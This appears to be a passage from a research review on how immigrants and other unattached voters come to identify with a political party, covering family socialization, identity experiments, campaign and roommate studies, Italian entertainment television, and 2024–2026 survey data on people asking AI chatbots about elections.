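Many immigrants have no party even after years of living in the United States. In the standard theories, people either inherit a party from their parents or choose the one closest to their views. Hajnal and Lee (2011) point out in *Why Americans Don't Join the Party* that neither theory fits immigrants well, because their parents had no American party to pass on and people who don't know what the parties stand for can't choose the closer one. In surveys from 2006 and 2008, only 44% of Latinos and 46% of Asian Americans called themselves Democrats or Republicans. Most of the others, about 38% of all Latinos and 36% of all Asian Americans, declined to place themselves at all, even as Independents, and gave answers like "don't know" or "none of the above."

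Taeku Lee, in *Civic Engagement as a Pathway to Partisanship Acquisition for Asian Americans*, argues that people must see "Democrat," "Republican" and "Independent" as meaningful categories before they can choose among them. He thinks information matters most for the first step, while ideology and racial identity guide the choice. In a survey from 2000 and 2001, 57% of Chinese and 59% of Vietnamese respondents said they did not think in these terms, were unsure or would not answer, compared with 20% of Indians and 24% of Koreans, so averages for "Asian Americans" describe few of the communities they cover.

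Some of this nonpartisanship depends on how researchers ask. Pérez, Lee and Mártir Luna (2025), in *Partisans of Color*, cite work showing that Asian Americans and Latinos look more partisan, and steadily so, when interviewers press those who say "not sure" to name the side they feel closer to. Someone who names a party only when pressed may vote for it reliably, but she has probably not thought about it much, so her first answer also helps in judging who is open to influence.

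The parties could do more to attract immigrants who have no party. James McCann, interviewed for the Russell Sage Foundation's *Political Party Identification Among Latino Immigrants*, says that these immigrants may be unable to have a party, not want one, or lack one "because nobody asked." Two-thirds of Latino immigrants could not vote at the time, so parties focused on turnout had little reason to approach them. The Nation's *The Gap Between New America and Old Politics* reports that 69% of Asian Americans said nobody had contacted them about the 2012 election, in a post-election survey sponsored by Asian American organizations.

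A century ago, American party machines courted some immigrant groups and ignored others, so historians think the usual account of that period is too rosy. In that account, parties did better than they do now, and a local party worker might call on a family within weeks of its arrival at Ellis Island. Lee's example of Morshed Alam, a chemist from Bangladesh, suggests how unwelcoming a modern party can be. Alam ran for the New York State Senate as a Democrat in 1996 and won the primary, but the county party never backed him. He still took 42% of the vote, with an organization of immigrants he had recruited himself.

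Hajnal and Lee conclude that people can reasonably respond to parties that ignore them by not identifying with one, which makes it harder to treat nonpartisanship as a gap in knowledge. Lee found that Asian Americans who took part in community life, such as by working with others on a local problem, were more likely to identify with a party. They may have learned more about politics, but they had also met people who could invite them into party politics.

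### Children who teach their parents

According to *Validating a Measure of Perceived Parent–Child Political Socialization*, a core assumption of the classic research on families is that parents know their country's political system and pass their politics on to their children. In immigrant families, the child may know the system better than the parents do.

Humphries, Muller and Schiller, in *The Political Socialization of Adolescent Children of Immigrants*, followed a national sample of American adolescents into young adulthood. Parents' education predicted later voter registration well among white adolescents whose families had been in the country for at least three generations, but less well among many minority children of immigrants. For Latino children of immigrants, taking harder high school courses was a stronger predictor of registering to vote and identifying with a party than it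 was for the white group. Schools may therefore provide some of the political education that parents can't, though the link could also arise because ambitious students choose harder courses.

British research on education points in the same direction as the American study. Magda Borkowska and Renee Luthra, at the University of Essex research centre MiSoC, used a long-running household survey to compare foreign-born parents with the children they had raised in the UK. In an explainer for MiSoC, they write that the link between education and political engagement is "broken" for these children, though "weaker" would be closer to their statistical results. Family background constrains these children less than it does others, but it also gives them less guidance.

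Swedish findings are more mixed. According to *Why Some Adolescents Are Open To Their Parents' Political Communication*, adolescents with at least one parent born in Sweden were more interested in politics than those with two foreign-born parents. But in *Basic Values Transform Political Interest into Diverse Political Values, Attitudes and Behaviors*, adolescents with two foreign-born parents reported slightly more collective political activity offline. In the United States, immigrants' party ties grow with length of residence. The European studies cover interest and participation, so they don't show whether the same happens in countries with many parties.

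Children can also influence their parents' politics. Up to a million children and teenagers joined the marches for immigrant rights in the spring of 2006. In *It's a Family Affair*, Trost and Bloemraad argue that parents and children in immigrant families learn about politics from each other and mobilize each other, partly because the children speak better English.

García-Castañon (2013), in *Theory of Multi-Tiered Membership*, describes parents and children learning together. When María, a Mexican immigrant, prepared for her citizenship exam, her American husband helped her study and relearned facts he had forgotten, while their daughter taught her the Pledge of Allegiance. Pedro, the eldest of three children, translated for his parents when they arrived and was still doing so two decades later.

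García-Castañon also describes Luis, the youngest son of immigrant parents and an American citizen from birth. Nobody at home talked about politics or took part in it, and as an adult Luis didn't vote or care about politics. He had gone to school in the United States and spoke English, but that wasn't enough to get him involved. He resembles the 18-year-old from the unpolitical home more than María does, and he had no obvious reason to ask anyone a political question.

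### Identity as a route to a party

Immigrants' sense of identity may also influence which party they choose. Pérez and colleagues propose that many Asian Americans and Latinos have to decide how much weight to give their racial identity and their American identity. That decision can pull them toward one party or the other, because people now associate the Democrats with racial minorities and the Republicans with a more traditional idea of who is American.

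To test this, the researchers combined surveys of about 20,000 Asian American and Latino adults conducted since 2006. They subtracted the importance each person gave to being American from the importance they gave to being Asian or Latino. About 27% put their American identity first. On average, people at the racial-identity end of the scale were 15 percentage points more Democratic than people at the American-identity end, after allowing for ideology, education, experience of discrimination and other factors. The researchers warn that this is a correlation. It is also weaker evidence about people with no party attachment, because the analysis of the largest survey left out respondents who named no party, about a third of the total.

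An experiment with 1,572 Latino adults provides better evidence of cause. Participants said how central each identity was to them and then read a mock news article. One version said many Latinos put their Latino identity first, another said many put their American identity first, and a third was about giant tortoises. After reading the article about Latino identity, people who valued that identity more reported an attachment to the Democrats that was 0.67 points stronger on a seven-point scale. People who valued their American identity more reported an attachment that was 0.35 points weaker. Pérez and colleagues think people dislike being put in a category they would not choose for themselves and use their party to correct the impression.

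If these findings are right, telling a new citizen what "Latino voters" want could push her toward a party or away from it, depending on something an assistant usually won't know. Answers that politely assume which group she belongs to may be the first kind to worry about.

Researchers disagree about whether being treated as an outsider has a similar effect. In the 2008 survey that Kuo and colleagues analysed, Asian Americans who reported racial discrimination were 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to identify as Democrats. The researchers then tested the effect of a slight in a university laboratory, where an assistant told some participants that the study was only for US citizens and added, "Are you a US citizen? I cannot tell." The study had 61 Asian participants and 53 white participants, who served as a comparison because the remark carried no racial message for them. Relative to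 its effect on white participants, the remark made Asian participants 13 percentage points more favourable to the Democrats on an index of six measures. Party identification, one of the six, shifted by 10 points, but the sample was too small for that result to be statistically significant.

Hopkins, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), in *Does Perceiving Discrimination Influence Partisanship among U.S. Immigrant Minorities?*, ran five experiments with 2,528 Asian American and Latino participants and found no effect on partisanship. In four of them, people read an article about either bias against their group or a tortoise. In the other, they read a politician's statement about either immigration or crime. In the national samples, the article about bias raised people's sense that their group faced discrimination by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it didn't change their feelings about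 the parties. Across the four student experiments, the estimated effect on party identification was 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error of about 0.03.

The two sets of results may both be right, since having a stranger doubt your citizenship to your face is more upsetting than reading about what happened to others. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that the survey correlation may arise partly because Democrats are readier to notice discrimination. The experiment on identity raises the possibility that a message about one's group attracts some people and repels others, so the average hardly moves. An assistant communicates through text on a screen, which is closer to what Hopkins and colleagues tested. Their larger experiments make it unlikely that a single factual answer about discrimination would change many people's party.

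### What one interview per person leaves open

Most of these surveys questioned each person only once, so researchers had to estimate the effect of ten more years in a country by comparing different people. Someone who had lived in Los Angeles for 25 years in 1993 had arrived in 1968, in a different wave of immigration from more recent arrivals. Immigrants who felt out of place may also have gone home, leaving long-term residents who were more attached to American life than the average newcomer will ever become. Either could make length of residence seem to have a larger effect than it does.

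Age at arrival might explain why immigrants who have lived in the country longer are more likely to have a party. Among immigrants of the same age, those who have stayed longer also arrived younger. A 45-year-old with 30 years in the country came at 15 and probably went to an American high school. Perhaps her schooling, rather than her later years in the country, explains why she has a party. Wong's results make this less likely, because among people with equal years of residence, those who arrived older were about as likely to have a party as those who arrived younger. Age at arrival could still matter, but only if arriving late made people less likely to have a party and being older made them more likely to have one by almost the same amount.

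Interviewing the same people repeatedly avoids much of this. McCann analysed surveys of that kind from several election cycles and reports that Latino immigrants' ties to the Democrats strengthened in campaign seasons and weakened afterwards, and that those who stopped identifying with the party usually moved to no party rather than to the Republicans. These shifts suggest that a newcomer's first tie to a party can be quite weak.

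### Which barriers an assistant could lower

Language is the barrier an assistant is best placed to lower. A Korean speaker in Los Angeles who wants to know what a ballot measure would do can ask in Korean, without waiting for her English to improve or her son to come home, provided that the answer is as good as it would be in English. But fluent English also lets people talk with coworkers and neighbours, so removing the language barrier to information would probably produce only part of the effect that Wong found.

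Lee thinks information matters most when it helps people understand what the parties are and why anyone would care which one wins, and an assistant can explain both. Wong's newspaper figures suggest that the effect may be modest. Immigrants who read about politics were more likely to identify with a party, but years of residence also had an effect that reading did not account for.

An AI assistant's help with citizenship might matter as much as any answer it gives to a political question. *The Integration of Immigrants into American Society* (National Academies, 2015) reports that more than nine in ten noncitizen Latinos in two national surveys said they would naturalize if they could. Those who had not applied cited language, cost and paperwork, and some did not understand the process. An assistant can explain the form and quiz someone for the civics test, but it can't pay the fee, which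 rose from $95 in 1996 to $680 in 2015, or give someone legal status.

The lack of an invitation is harder for an assistant to make up for. A party worker who knocks on doors reaches people who had not been thinking about politics, while an assistant mostly responds to questions. María would have had plenty to ask because she had an exam to pass and a daughter to think about, but Luis might use an assistant every day for years without bringing up an election.

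## Experiments with friends, parties and media

James McCann suggested that some immigrants have no party "because nobody asked." Researchers can test this by randomly choosing which immigrants to ask. People choose their own friends and newspapers, so a survey finding that Democrats have Democratic friends can't show whether the friendship or the politics came first. When contact depends instead on a random draw, a housing office's roommate assignments or whether hills block a broadcast signal, the people exposed to an influence should otherwise be similar to those who weren't, so a later difference between them probably comes from that influence.

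### A campaign and a one-minute advertisement

McCann and Nishikawa Chávez followed Mexican immigrants through an ordinary campaign. Their interviewers telephoned 753 immigrants in Dallas, San Diego and north-central Indiana in June 2006, and reached 264 of them again after the midterm elections in November. The share who called themselves Democrats rose from 14% to 31%, while the Republican share fell from 9% to 6%. In separate surveys of Latinos born in the United States, the Democratic share was 42% in June and 41% in October.

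The 264 people who answered twice were already a little more Democratic in June, at 18%, so the Democratic share among them rose by 13 percentage points rather than 17. That is still a large change for five months, but about half of them had no party in either interview, and only 1% were Republicans both times.

This part of the study had no control group, because everyone was exposed to the campaign. That spring, immigrants had marched against a bill from the Republican-controlled House that would have imposed severe criminal penalties on people without papers. The dispute may have made many immigrants readier to side with the Democrats. The study's long interview about politics, held in June, may also have led some participants to follow the campaign more closely.

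McCann and Nishikawa Chávez expected the campaign to most affect recent arrivals and people with little education or interest in politics. But of everything they measured, only identifying with a party in June clearly predicted identifying with one in November. Under the updating formula, people with the least experience should move furthest, so this result is some evidence against it. The sample was so small, though, that the researchers could have detected only large differences.

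In a September 2008 experiment, interviewers telephoned 1,023 Mexican immigrants in San Antonio and north-central Indiana. During the call, they played a 60-second Spanish radio advertisement for Barack Obama to 262 people chosen at random, one for John McCain to another 250, and nothing to the remaining 511. Both were real campaign advertisements. Obama's featured a young-sounding man with a middle-class Mexican accent, and McCain's featured his former roommate, a native Spanish speaker. Both speakers warmly endorsed the candidate and appealed to solidarity between cultures.

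A minute or two later, 74% of the people who had heard Obama's advertisement rated him above McCain, compared with 54% of the control group. McCain's advertisement had a similar effect, with 34% of those who heard it rating him above Obama, compared with 12% of the control group. Opinions of the parties moved less. The share rating the Democrats above the Republicans was 12 points higher after Obama's advertisement, and the share preferring the Republicans was 6 points higher after McCain's.

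After the election, interviewers reached 486 of the 1,023 people again. The table shows how those 486 described themselves in September, before hearing anything, and again in November.

| | No advertisement (243 people) | Obama advertisement (133) | McCain advertisement (110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, September | 35% | 42% | 39% |
| Democrats, November | 47% | 62% | 52% |
| Republicans, September | 7% | 7% | 11% |
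| Republicans, November | 7% | 8% | 8% |

The advertisement's effect was probably smaller than the gap between 62% and 47%, which McCann and Nishikawa Chávez call extraordinary for such a small intervention. The Obama group was already 7 points more Democratic than the control group before anyone heard an advertisement. It then gained 20 points while the control group gained 12, a difference of 8 points. With groups this small, the margin of error on that difference is at least 8 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. But subtracting the full 7-point initial difference may correct too much, because chance differences in answers this changeable tend to shrink by the next interview. The best estimate probably lies between 8 and 15 points.

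Even an 8-point effect would be surprising. The control group lived through the same autumn of news, rallies and advertising and became 12 points more Democratic, so one extra minute of radio would have had two-thirds the effect of everything else combined. McCann and Nishikawa Chávez suggest that the rest of the campaign sustained the early change. That is possible, but the immediate results are more reliable because they include all 1,023 people.

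The McCain result is the most useful for understanding unattached people. Hearing his advertisement made many people like him, but it didn't gain his party any members. In the control group, 10% thought the Republicans represented immigrants better than the Democrats did, compared with 12% of those who heard the advertisement. Many of these immigrants had no party but had already firmly ruled one out, so unattached people can be open to one party and closed to the other.

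Both studies stopped just after an election, when party ties should be strongest. In McCann's later surveys, such ties weakened after campaigns ended, so some of the people who had newly identified as Democrats in November 2008 may no longer have done so by the following summer.

### A letter with a registration form

An advertisement praises a candidate, so people who join the party afterwards may simply have liked what they heard. In *Party Affiliation, Partisanship, and Political Beliefs*, Gerber, Huber and Washington (2009) prompted people to join a party without praising one. Connecticut holds closed primaries, in which only voters registered with a party can help choose its candidate. In January 2008 the researchers surveyed registered voters who belonged to no party and found 1,540 who declined to call themselves Democrats or Republicans but felt closer to one of the two. Two weeks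 before the presidential primary, they sent a random half of these people a letter containing the primary's date, the rule about registration and a blank registration form.

In June the researchers checked the state's records and surveyed about a third of the 1,540 again. Among the people they reached, the letter had raised the share registered with the party they leaned toward by 7.2 percentage points. It had also raised the share who thought of themselves as belonging to that party, by 7 to 8 points in the main estimates and by about 5 in a simple comparison of the two groups. These effects on identity are only just distinguishable from zero.

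Gerber and colleagues also combined people's planned vote for November, whom they remembered supporting in 2000 and their ratings of the two parties into one index. The letter shifted this index toward each person's own side, but it did not shift opinions on Iraq, taxes on the rich or the economy. The researchers note that most people had probably already made up their minds on these issues, and that a party may take longer than a few months to change its supporters' opinions.

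Gerber and colleagues think the most likely explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes don't match. Someone who has just registered as a Republican may find it easier to think well of Republicans than to question why she registered. Campaign mail is a less likely cause. The state did not add the new registrations to its voter file until about the end of April, and people who got the letter did not report more contact with campaigns than people who didn't.

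The size of the effect is hard to explain, however. If the letter worked only by getting people to register, and about 7 in every 100 registered because of it, then nearly all 7 would have had to start thinking of themselves as Democrats or Republicans, which seems too many. Either chance inflated the estimate or the letter also affected people who thought about registering but never sent the form.

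Results for voters who leaned toward neither party, the group closest to being unattached, support the idea that thinking about the choice was enough. The letter led a few of them to register as Democrats, perhaps because Obama and Hillary Clinton were in a close race. But it also made them about 9 to 12 points more likely to say in June that they still leaned toward neither party. Only 210 such people answered both surveys, so this may be chance. If it is real, being asked to choose a party makes people surer of what they already felt, even if they favored neither.

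J-PAL's *Understanding the Connection Between Party Affiliation, Partisanship, and Political Beliefs*, a summary from a research centre that promotes randomized trials, suggests more broadly that asking people to state which group they belong to, as governments and other organizations often do, may itself change their attitudes. An assistant would be doing something similar if it asked a new voter which party she feels closer to in order to give her a more relevant answer.

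### Roommates and friends

Universities create a natural experiment when they assign strangers to share a room. In *Parents, Peers and Political Participation*, Gomez and Pietryka (2025) studied first-year students who arrived at Florida State University in 2016 and had not chosen their roommates. They asked students for permission to look up their voting records, and both roommates agreed in 225 pairs.

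In the 2016 election, both roommates voted or neither did in 63% of pairs. Some pairs would match by chance, so the researchers reshuffled the students into imaginary pairs 10,000 times. The real roommates matched 7 percentage points more often than the imaginary ones. But students in the same building might also be alike because they could afford the same rent or had the same walk to the polling station. When the researchers shuffled students only among people of the same gender in the same hall and type of suite, the excess fell to 3 points, which could be chance. In 2018, the excess on this stricter test was 5 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. In 2020, when far more students voted, there was no clear excess.

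Living with a stranger for a few months therefore seems to have affected whether students voted, and the effect was still there two years later. Voting may have become a habit for some of them. But Gomez and Pietryka measured turnout, not party choice, so a student who went to the polls with her roommate could have voted for the opposing party.

*College students' political views shift closer to their roommates' views over time* (Ellwood, 2021) describes a study in which political scientist Logan Strother and colleagues surveyed 1,641 students at two American universities in August 2009, before term began, and again the following spring. The universities had assigned the rooms, though they considered some preferences, such as whether a student smoked. Students placed themselves on a five-step scale from far left to far right, and 76% gave the same answer both times. Those who changed tended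 to move toward their roommate's view.

The roommate's views in August still predicted a student's views in spring after the researchers controlled for the student's own starting point. This is better evidence of influence than movement toward the roommate, which is weak evidence by itself. A far-left student with a conservative roommate, for example, can only move toward the roommate, because the scale has no step further left.

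Other evidence suggests that roommates change few opinions. Gomez and Pietryka describe an earlier study of randomly assigned roommates by David Nickerson, who asked about a wide range of political subjects and found clear changes on only two. Students became less favourable to President George W. Bush and more favourable to gay people.

Roommates don't always like each other, so Algan, Dalvit and colleagues tried to measure the effect of friendship itself in *Friendship Networks and Political Opinions* (2020). They studied students who started in 2013 at Sciences Po, the Paris university that has trained most recent French presidents. In the last week of August, the university assigned the new students alphabetically to groups of about 16 for games and tours of Paris, with no politics, and dissolved the groups before classes started. Two students from the same group were 17 percentage points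 more likely to become lasting friends than two from different groups.

The following March, students from the same group also had slightly more similar political opinions. Assuming that this similarity came only from the extra friendships, the researchers divided it by 17% to estimate the effect of one friendship. They concluded that becoming friends narrowed the gap between two students' opinions by more than half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. The calculation would overstate the effect if group members influenced each other in other ways, for example through mutual acquaintances.

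Friendship had the most effect on pairs who had similar views before they met. These friends often joined the same political associations, which gave them more chances to talk about politics and more people to agree with. Friends who started far apart did not join the same associations, and their opinions did not clearly become more alike. Even among similar pairs, friendship mostly kept opinions from drifting apart rather than bringing them closer. The students Algan and colleagues studied were unusually political, and a tenth of them belonged to a party. A friend would probably influence an 18-year-old with no political attachments mainly by taking her along to political activities.

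None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether friends can change someone's politics for life. The best-known evidence that they can is Theodore Newcomb's study of Bennington College in Vermont, which Gomez and Pietryka describe. Its students in the 1930s came mostly from conservative families, became more liberal there, and were mostly still liberal fifty years later. But they had chosen the college and their friends, so part of the change might have happened anyway.

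### Television without news

The longest-lasting effect in this research came from soap operas, cartoons and quiz shows. In the early 1980s, about a decade before he entered politics, Silvio Berlusconi built up the Italian television network later called Mediaset. It broadcast no news programmes until 1991. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) compared towns that could receive the network before 1985 with towns that got it a few years later.

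Towns with early access might have been richer or more urban, so the researchers relied on differences in signal caused by obstacles such as hills. They used engineering software and the location and power of all 1,710 transmitters operating in 1985 to calculate the signal in each of Italy's roughly 8,100 municipalities, then calculated how strong each signal would have been on flat land. Two neighbouring towns at the same distance from a transmitter could receive different signals because a hill stood in front of one of them, and the hill was unlikely to affect votes in any other way once the researchers had allowed for the terrain. They had no figures on who watched in those years, so they measured access rather than viewing.

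When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party Forza Italia did about 1 percentage point better in towns that had early access to Mediaset, his television network. The advantage lasted through five elections, until 2008. The difference is small, but nearly the whole country could receive Mediaset by 1990, so Durante and colleagues were measuring the effect of only a few extra years of access.

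The effect was close to 10 points among people who were under 10 or at least 55 when the network reached them, the groups that watched the most television. People in between, including those in their late teens and early twenties, were affected less, which does not fit the impressionable-years view very well. Heavy viewing seems to have mattered more than being at an impressionable age.

Children and older viewers probably came to support Berlusconi for different reasons. People who had early access to his television network as children did worse as adults on tests of reading and arithmetic, took less interest in politics and joined fewer voluntary associations. Berlusconi was especially popular with less educated and less engaged voters, and he spoke more simply than his rivals. Older viewers had become attached to the network, so when it introduced news in 1991 they watched that too, and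 the news strongly favoured Berlusconi.

Children with early access do not seem to have formed a lasting attachment to a party. In 2013 Forza Italia's advantage disappeared, and towns with early access gave more support to the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by a former comedian. The two parties had little in common ideologically, but both had a famous leader and a populist style. Early access probably created a lasting preference for that kind of politician.

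The older viewers are a closer parallel to people who use assistants. They came for entertainment, grew used to the source and later got their politics from it. A study that measured only the effect of one political answer would miss the years in which the user came to trust the assistant.

### Viewers who already had a side

People who already have a party are harder to sway, at least in how they describe themselves. McCann and Nishikawa Chávez used a national survey in which the same people were interviewed in January 2008 and again after that year's election. Party identification hardly changed among US-born Latinos, African Americans and white people, even though the campaign was one of the most intense in decades.

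Their beliefs may be easier to change. In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel. CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that the roughly 800 viewers watched about 14 hours of Fox a week and that 92% called themselves Republicans. The researchers assigned more than 300 of them to a treatment group. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they explained that they paid this group to watch the rival channel CNN for 30 days.

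*Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* reports that Fox News viewers learned from watching CNN and became more moderate. In an interview, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla attribute this to selective reporting, meaning that each network leaves out news that would hurt its own side. Even loyal Republicans could therefore learn from an unfriendly source, but they were paid to watch it for a month, and people who change their minds about some facts and attitudes may keep their party.

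Exposure to the other side can also push people away. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, paid Democrats and Republicans to follow Twitter bots that reposted messages from the other side's politicians and opinion leaders. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative. An unattached person has no party to defend, so she is less likely to react this way. But the immigrants who stayed cool toward the Republicans after hearing McCain's advertisement show that having no party doesn't guarantee an open mind.

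### Whether an invitation does more than facts

Several of these influences contained little or no information about policy. The Connecticut letter moved people toward a party even though it left out what either party stood for, and Mediaset broadcast game shows. At Sciences Po, friendship had the most effect on students who later joined an association together. By contrast, political facts changed what Fox viewers believed, and a neutral chatbot barely changed party preference in a later experiment. These results fit the account that identifying with a party is a form of group membership.

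Answers from the 2008 advertising experiment also fit it. In the control group, 31% said the Democrats best represented Latinos, and 31% said they best represented immigrants. Among people who had heard Obama's advertisement, the figures were 42% and 41%. The advertisement seems to have changed their picture of who belonged in the party. Donald Green and his colleagues would expect that picture to matter more than a list of the party's policies.

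But none of these researchers gave one group an invitation and another an equally long and friendly account of the parties' policies, a comparison that would settle the question. The two are also hard to separate. "This party represents people like you" is both an invitation and a claim about the party, and a voter of the kind Downs described would want to know whether the claim was true. McCann and Nishikawa Chávez concede that their design can't show exactly why the advertisement worked.

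Invitations also fail when people don't believe them. McCain's speaker was as warm as Obama's, but the immigrants who heard him liked McCain and still did not feel that his party wanted them.

An assistant can't issue an invitation of this kind, but it can tell people how to register with a party, as the Connecticut letter did. If a new citizen asks how to vote in next month's primary, she may need to know that she must first register with a party, and an accurate answer would include the deadline and perhaps the form. That answer favours neither side, but if Gerber and colleagues are right, it could do more to lead her to identify with a party than a careful comparison of the candidates would, although the party would be the one she already leaned toward.

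## Who asks assistants about politics

An assistant can influence new voters only if they ask it about politics or come across its answers while doing something else. Surveys measure direct questions to assistants fairly well but accidental exposure poorly. Most surveys call these assistants "AI chatbots".

### Voters who asked about an election

In the week before Britain's general election of July 2024, as many as 32% of chatbot users, and 13% of eligible voters, used conversational AI to look for political information relevant to their choice. ChatGPT had been released less than two years earlier. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, reports these figures from a representative survey of 2,499 people by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

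American figures from 2026 are lower. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots to find out about the midterm elections, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. Among people who used chatbots at all, the share was 15%, less than half the British figure. The British figure covers the last week of a general election, when more people are paying attention, while Pew's interviews ended more than two weeks before a midterm vote, so the difference doesn't mean that interest fell between 2024 and 2026.

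Most of these Americans wanted facts. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news report on the survey, 76% of them looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked claims they had heard elsewhere. But 40% of them, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on choosing whom to vote for. The same share asked about practical matters such as registration, which was the subject of the letter that drew some Connecticut voters closer to a party.

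In May, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters about their plans. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15% were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, nearly twice the share Pew found in October. Some people probably never did what they had planned, but the polls also reached different people. Change Research recruited registered voters through online ads and text messages, while Pew interviews a panel selected at random from all adults.

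Younger people were more likely to use chatbots in both polls and in an international news survey described in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

| What people reported | All | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates (US registered voters, May 2026) | 15% | 21% (under 35) | 8% (over 65) |
| Using a chatbot for information on the midterms (US adults, October 2026) | 8% | 11% (under 50) | 4% (50 and over) |
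| Used a chatbot for news in the past week (international, 2026) | 10% | 17% (youngest group) | 5% (oldest group) |

The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% did so at least occasionally. "Politics" covers much more than one election, so someone who asked a chatbot about a tariff once last year could truthfully say she had used one for this purpose. In the same poll, 63% were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for.

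### The unattached and the already interested

Young people are more likely than their grandparents to ask an assistant about an election and less likely to have a firm party tie. But evidence on political interest suggests that assistants do not mainly reach people without firm party ties.

In the Change Research poll, 9% of voters who were undecided about the congressional election expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15% of those backing the Democrats and 17% of those backing the Republicans. Independents were the most likely to say they were very unlikely to use one, at 68%. Undecided voters were also less likely to use any of the other sources in the poll, so their reluctance has more to do with politics than with AI. Voters who are undecided about one election aren't necessarily unattached, but the two groups probably overlap.

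News habits follow the same pattern. The Reuters Institute found that 19% of people who were extremely interested in news had used a chatbot for it in the past week, compared with 7% of those who were not very interested. Use was also above average among people who placed themselves very far to the left or right. Age and interest could both matter, and the most interested people in each age group may do most of the asking. The published breakdowns are by age or by interest, but not both, so they don't show how many uninterested 18-year-olds ask an assistant about politics.

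The voters interviewed in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), first published in the New York Times, mostly knew what they wanted. Chris Johnson, a registered Republican who had voted in every Georgia election for 40 years, asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian. Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat facing 61 candidates for governor, asked Claude who best matched his values. Someone with few settled views can't make requests like these. She would have to ask what the parties stand for, and the assistant's description of them could influence what she comes to want.

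### Immigrants and other languages

These surveys contain little information about immigrants. The closest figure comes from the Change Research poll, in which 21% of voters of color planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 12% of white voters. But "voters of color" includes both new citizens and people whose families have been American for centuries. Age may also explain some of the difference, since US voters of color are younger on average. And because the poll covered only registered voters, it left out immigrants who had not become citizens.

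Pew interviewed people only in English and Spanish, so it would have missed many Korean and Chinese speakers, unlike the Los Angeles survey that Wong used.

Some people appear to use assistants to get around a language barrier. The Reuters Institute found that 33% of people who used chatbots for news did so partly to translate it into their preferred language. Some of them must be immigrants following the politics of a new country, but the figure would also include people reading foreign news at home, such as a Brazilian in São Paulo reading about an American election.

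### Homework, search results and advice

An 18-year-old from an unpolitical home is more likely to ask an assistant for help with an essay than to ask it about an election. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, found that 86% of American children aged 9 to 17 use AI and nearly a quarter use it every day. According to SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026), the survey recruited its 1,204 children through parents who already belonged to a survey panel, so it misses families that avoid surveys. In Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), 70% of teenagers said they used AI for schoolwork.

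Advice is another possible route. *Kids increasingly turn to AI before adults for help with school* (Local News Matters, 2026) reports that about half of the 9- to 17-year-olds had sought information about their health or advice about future goals and decisions. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information and 68% had asked it for advice. In the United States, Canada and Britain, 20% used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil.

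None of these figures separates political subjects from other subjects. A history essay on the New Deal or a question about paying for college can easily lead to a disputed policy, while algebra rarely does. Gallup's age range includes first-time voters, but the survey covers AI use in general, not what they ask before their first election.

Many adults now read AI-written answers without opening an assistant, because search engines put summaries above their results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 77% of US adults said they saw such summaries at least sometimes. The share who saw them often or extremely often had risen from 45% to 59% in a year, though part of the rise may come from people noticing them more. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) reports that people who saw a summary were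 less likely to visit another website.

Search could be the largest route for election information, since 62% of the voters in the Change Research poll planned to use Google to learn about candidates. But caucusai notes that nobody knows what share of political searches produce an AI summary. Google turns summaries off for some news searches, especially on breaking stories, but leaves them on for many background questions, the kind of question a new citizen asks when searching for the difference between two parties.

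Getting news from chatbots is less common. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports Pew's finding that 15% of US adults do so at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never do. But Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) reports that the Reuters Institute found no rise in the United States or Britain. The Reuters Institute counts people who used a chatbot for news in the past week, while Pew asks how often people use one for news. Occasional use may have grown while weekly use stayed flat.

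### What people type

Unlike surveys, conversation logs don't depend on people's memory and honesty, but they come only from users who agreed to have their conversations published. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.3 million conversations from three public collections dating from 2023 to 2025. Language models labelled each user message, and Zu counted a conversation as political if at least one of these messages dealt with government or public affairs.

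By this measure, 3.9% of conversations were political. In WildChat, the largest collection, the figure was 3.3%, and 4.8% of those political conversations were about elections and voting, or roughly one in 600 of all WildChat conversations. The political share was much higher, at 18.7%, in a collection of conversations that users had shared by public link, presumably because people share what they want others to read. Because of these differences, Zu warns against treating any of the percentages as estimates for all users.

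WildChat's figure of one conversation in 600 is compatible with Pew's finding that 15% of chatbot users had asked about the midterms, because Pew counted people rather than conversations. Suppose 100 people each have 40 conversations in the month before an election, and 15 of them ask about it once. Then 15% of the people would have asked about the election, but only 15 of the 4,000 conversations, or about 0.4%, would be about it. WildChat also covers people around the world and many months without an election, which lowers its figure further.

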